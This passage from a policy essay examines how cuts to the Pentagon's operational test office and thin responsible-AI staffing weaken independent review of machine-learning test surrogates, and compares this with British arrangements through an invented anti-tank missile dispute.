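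The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They said this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. These are the views of people whose office had just lost most of its staff, and GAO does not identify a faulty weapon that the office missed. But GAO's own auditors concluded that the cuts limit how widely and deeply the office can oversee testing.

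Two less visible losses matter for machine-learning evidence. The order ended the office's contract support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that managed its test data, and for about two months staff could not properly access those data. The Director still had the legal right to see everything, but someone trying to check a surrogate against old firings would have lacked the data to do it. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the department needs its own data store.

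The order also led to the removal of the senior civilian deputies. According to audit passages in the letter from Senator Warren's office, their rank had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes. A mid-ranking official who understands a surrogate may still find it hard to tell a general that the general's evidence is inadequate.

Programmes can also escape scrutiny through the middle tier of acquisition, the department's route for rapid prototyping and fielding. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the Director's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts in February 2026, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Staff told GAO that the services might use the route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests.

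Congress responded in its defence act for fiscal 2026 by telling the Secretary to request enough money each year for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, the current section 139 requires enough staff and funding for the office and allows the Director to hire federally funded research centres if the Secretary provides the money. Warren and Norcross argue that the department is not meeting these requirements. In June 2026 the office was still analysing its workload.

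By 31 July the office had also removed its past annual reports from its website. Section 139 requires an unclassified version of each annual report for Congress but does not mention publication, so the department may be within the letter of the law. Outsiders can no longer compare what the Director said about a weapon with what happened to it later. Terrill reports that the department says the cuts will save money, while its critics reply that they could lead to costly mistakes.

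### Who oversees responsible AI

The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, oversees responsible AI across the department, and GAO examined that work in October 2026. GAO's findings concern AI in general, from target recognition to office agents, and it did not look at test tools separately.

CDAO writes the guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out. GAO recommended that CDAO define the roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule of the forum where they are supposed to resolve problems together, and that it deal with its shortage of responsible-AI staff. Oliverio reported that only three of ten authorised posts were filled. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026. It never intended the responsible-AI staff to examine them all, but three people could do little to help a test team that asked for advice on a surrogate.

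GAO's account also raises a doubt about independence, because CDAO leads both the adoption of AI and the oversight of its responsible use. Officials told GAO that CDAO's responsible-AI division was to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment and testing, while also streamlining policy barriers. These aims conflict only when a tool is bad, and then the same people have to choose between them.

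In August 2025 the department also moved CDAO, which had reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, under the Under Secretary for research and engineering, who approves developmental test plans for the largest programmes. The move might help, since one official can now connect AI guidance with test policy, though disputes over speed and caution may now end one level lower.

### Faster testing with fewer reviewers

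The case for leaner testing is serious. While soldiers wait years for a better missile, they fight with a worse one. In the letter the UK Ministry of Defence published in June 2026, Britain's defence leaders say they want the forces to adopt AI faster than their adversaries. Having two organisations analyse the same firings separately also looks like duplication, and GAO's auditors accepted that the 2025 changes had streamlined some of the office's processes.

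Testing can be made faster without cutting reviewers, though. In December 2025 GAO recommended quicker, iterative testing with digital twins (detailed digital copies of a weapon), but it also wanted testers to help shape each programme's plans from the start. The department agreed fully with seven of the thirteen recommendations, partly with five, and rejected one. According to the senator's letter, it had carried out none of them by August 2026. A reviewer who joins early can reject a surrogate's training plan in an afternoon, but the same objection raised after the winter trials delays the programme by a year.

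Having fewer reviewers and more automated evidence is worse than having either alone, because both weaken the same safeguard. As an example with invented figures, suppose 2 per cent of test results are badly wrong, reviewers examine 80 per cent of all results, and they catch nine in ten of the bad ones they examine. About 6 bad results in every 1,000 then get through.

| Bad results produced | Share examined | Bad results that get through, per 1,000 |
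|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 5.6 |
| 2% | 40% | 12.8 |
| 4% | 80% | 11.2 |
| 4% | 40% | 25.6 |
| 1% | 40% | 6.4 |

Halving the review or doubling the errors roughly doubles the number of errors that get through, and doing both more than quadruples it. The last row supports the reformers' best argument, that if automation halves the errors, an organisation can halve its reviewing and be hardly worse off. But it has to know that the errors have halved, and finding that out is the reviewers' job. The department would therefore need to evaluate its tools before cutting review staff.

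Reviewers could use AI too. Warren and Norcross asked how the Director's office will judge its success and which staff duties, if any, automation and AI might supplement. Simple software could check more reliably than a tired official that every prediction in a report lies within the surrogate's permitted region. It is harder to judge whether that region was set correctly. MOD minutes from December 2025 record a related worry that, if machines increasingly run compliance checks and ethical reviews, human oversight may come second to the technology's requirements. Members also wanted the ministry to establish ways for people to disagree with the machine.

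### A disagreement about a surrogate

Suppose the invented anti-tank missile is a major American programme. Its surrogate predicts a 93 per cent hit rate at −30 °C. The programme manager proposes to fire two missiles in the cold instead of 22 and to use the surrogate's predictions in place of the other 20 firings. An analyst at the Army's operational test agency objects that none of the firings the surrogate is based on took place below −10 °C.

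The manager is right that a missile with a true hit rate of 93 per cent would get through 22 shots without a miss only about one time in five, so the full test would probably fail a weapon that meets its requirement. The manager offers a compromise of eight cold shots, with at least seven hits needed to pass. The analyst calculates, also correctly, that a missile with a true hit rate of 70 per cent would pass that test about one time in four. The risk of failing a sound missile is a reason to discuss how much confidence the Army needs, or to pay for a larger test that allows some misses, but it is not evidence of how the battery behaves in the cold.

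They cannot agree, so the analyst's agency must decide whether to accredit the surrogate. It refuses to do so for any temperature below −10 °C. The manager complains to the head of the service, who oversees the agency and badly wants the missile. The agency might keep to its refusal, or it might give in and accept two shots and a discussion of limitations as adequate.

The plan then goes to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who does not answer to the Army and can decide whether the Army may use the predictions in place of shots. The Director can ask for the surrogate's training data, see that it contains no cold firings, and withhold written approval until the plan includes enough missiles. The Director could also agree with the manager and waive accreditation.

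Suppose the Director insists on firings in the cold, and 15 of the Army's 22 missiles hit. The Director reports that the missile is not effective at −30 °C. The milestone decision authority can still approve full production once Congress has the report, perhaps with a new battery to follow, but would at least be accepting the fault knowingly.

If the missile were one of the programmes no longer on the oversight list, the plan would probably stay inside the Army, and the agency's refusal would be the last independent obstacle. The law lets the Director take back the power of approval by designating a programme as major. But someone in the Director's office would first have to hear about the dispute, and the office had five civilian posts for land warfare in January.

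In Britain the same disagreement would go to the risk owner, even if that person belonged to the programme. If the surrogate's ethical risk is rated major, the committee that approved its use should see the case again, because it approved on the understanding that the controls worked. The RAISO can only make sure somebody deals with the objection. A safety auditor would have a say if the predictions supported a safety claim. Britain appears to have no official with the American Director's legal power to hold up a test plan.

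A British test team can make up for part of this before it fits the surrogate. The trial plan can name someone outside the programme to settle disputes about the surrogate's validity, and can set a deadline for the decision that falls before the range booking lapses. It should also state what happens if that person misses the deadline. The safe default is to fire the missiles.
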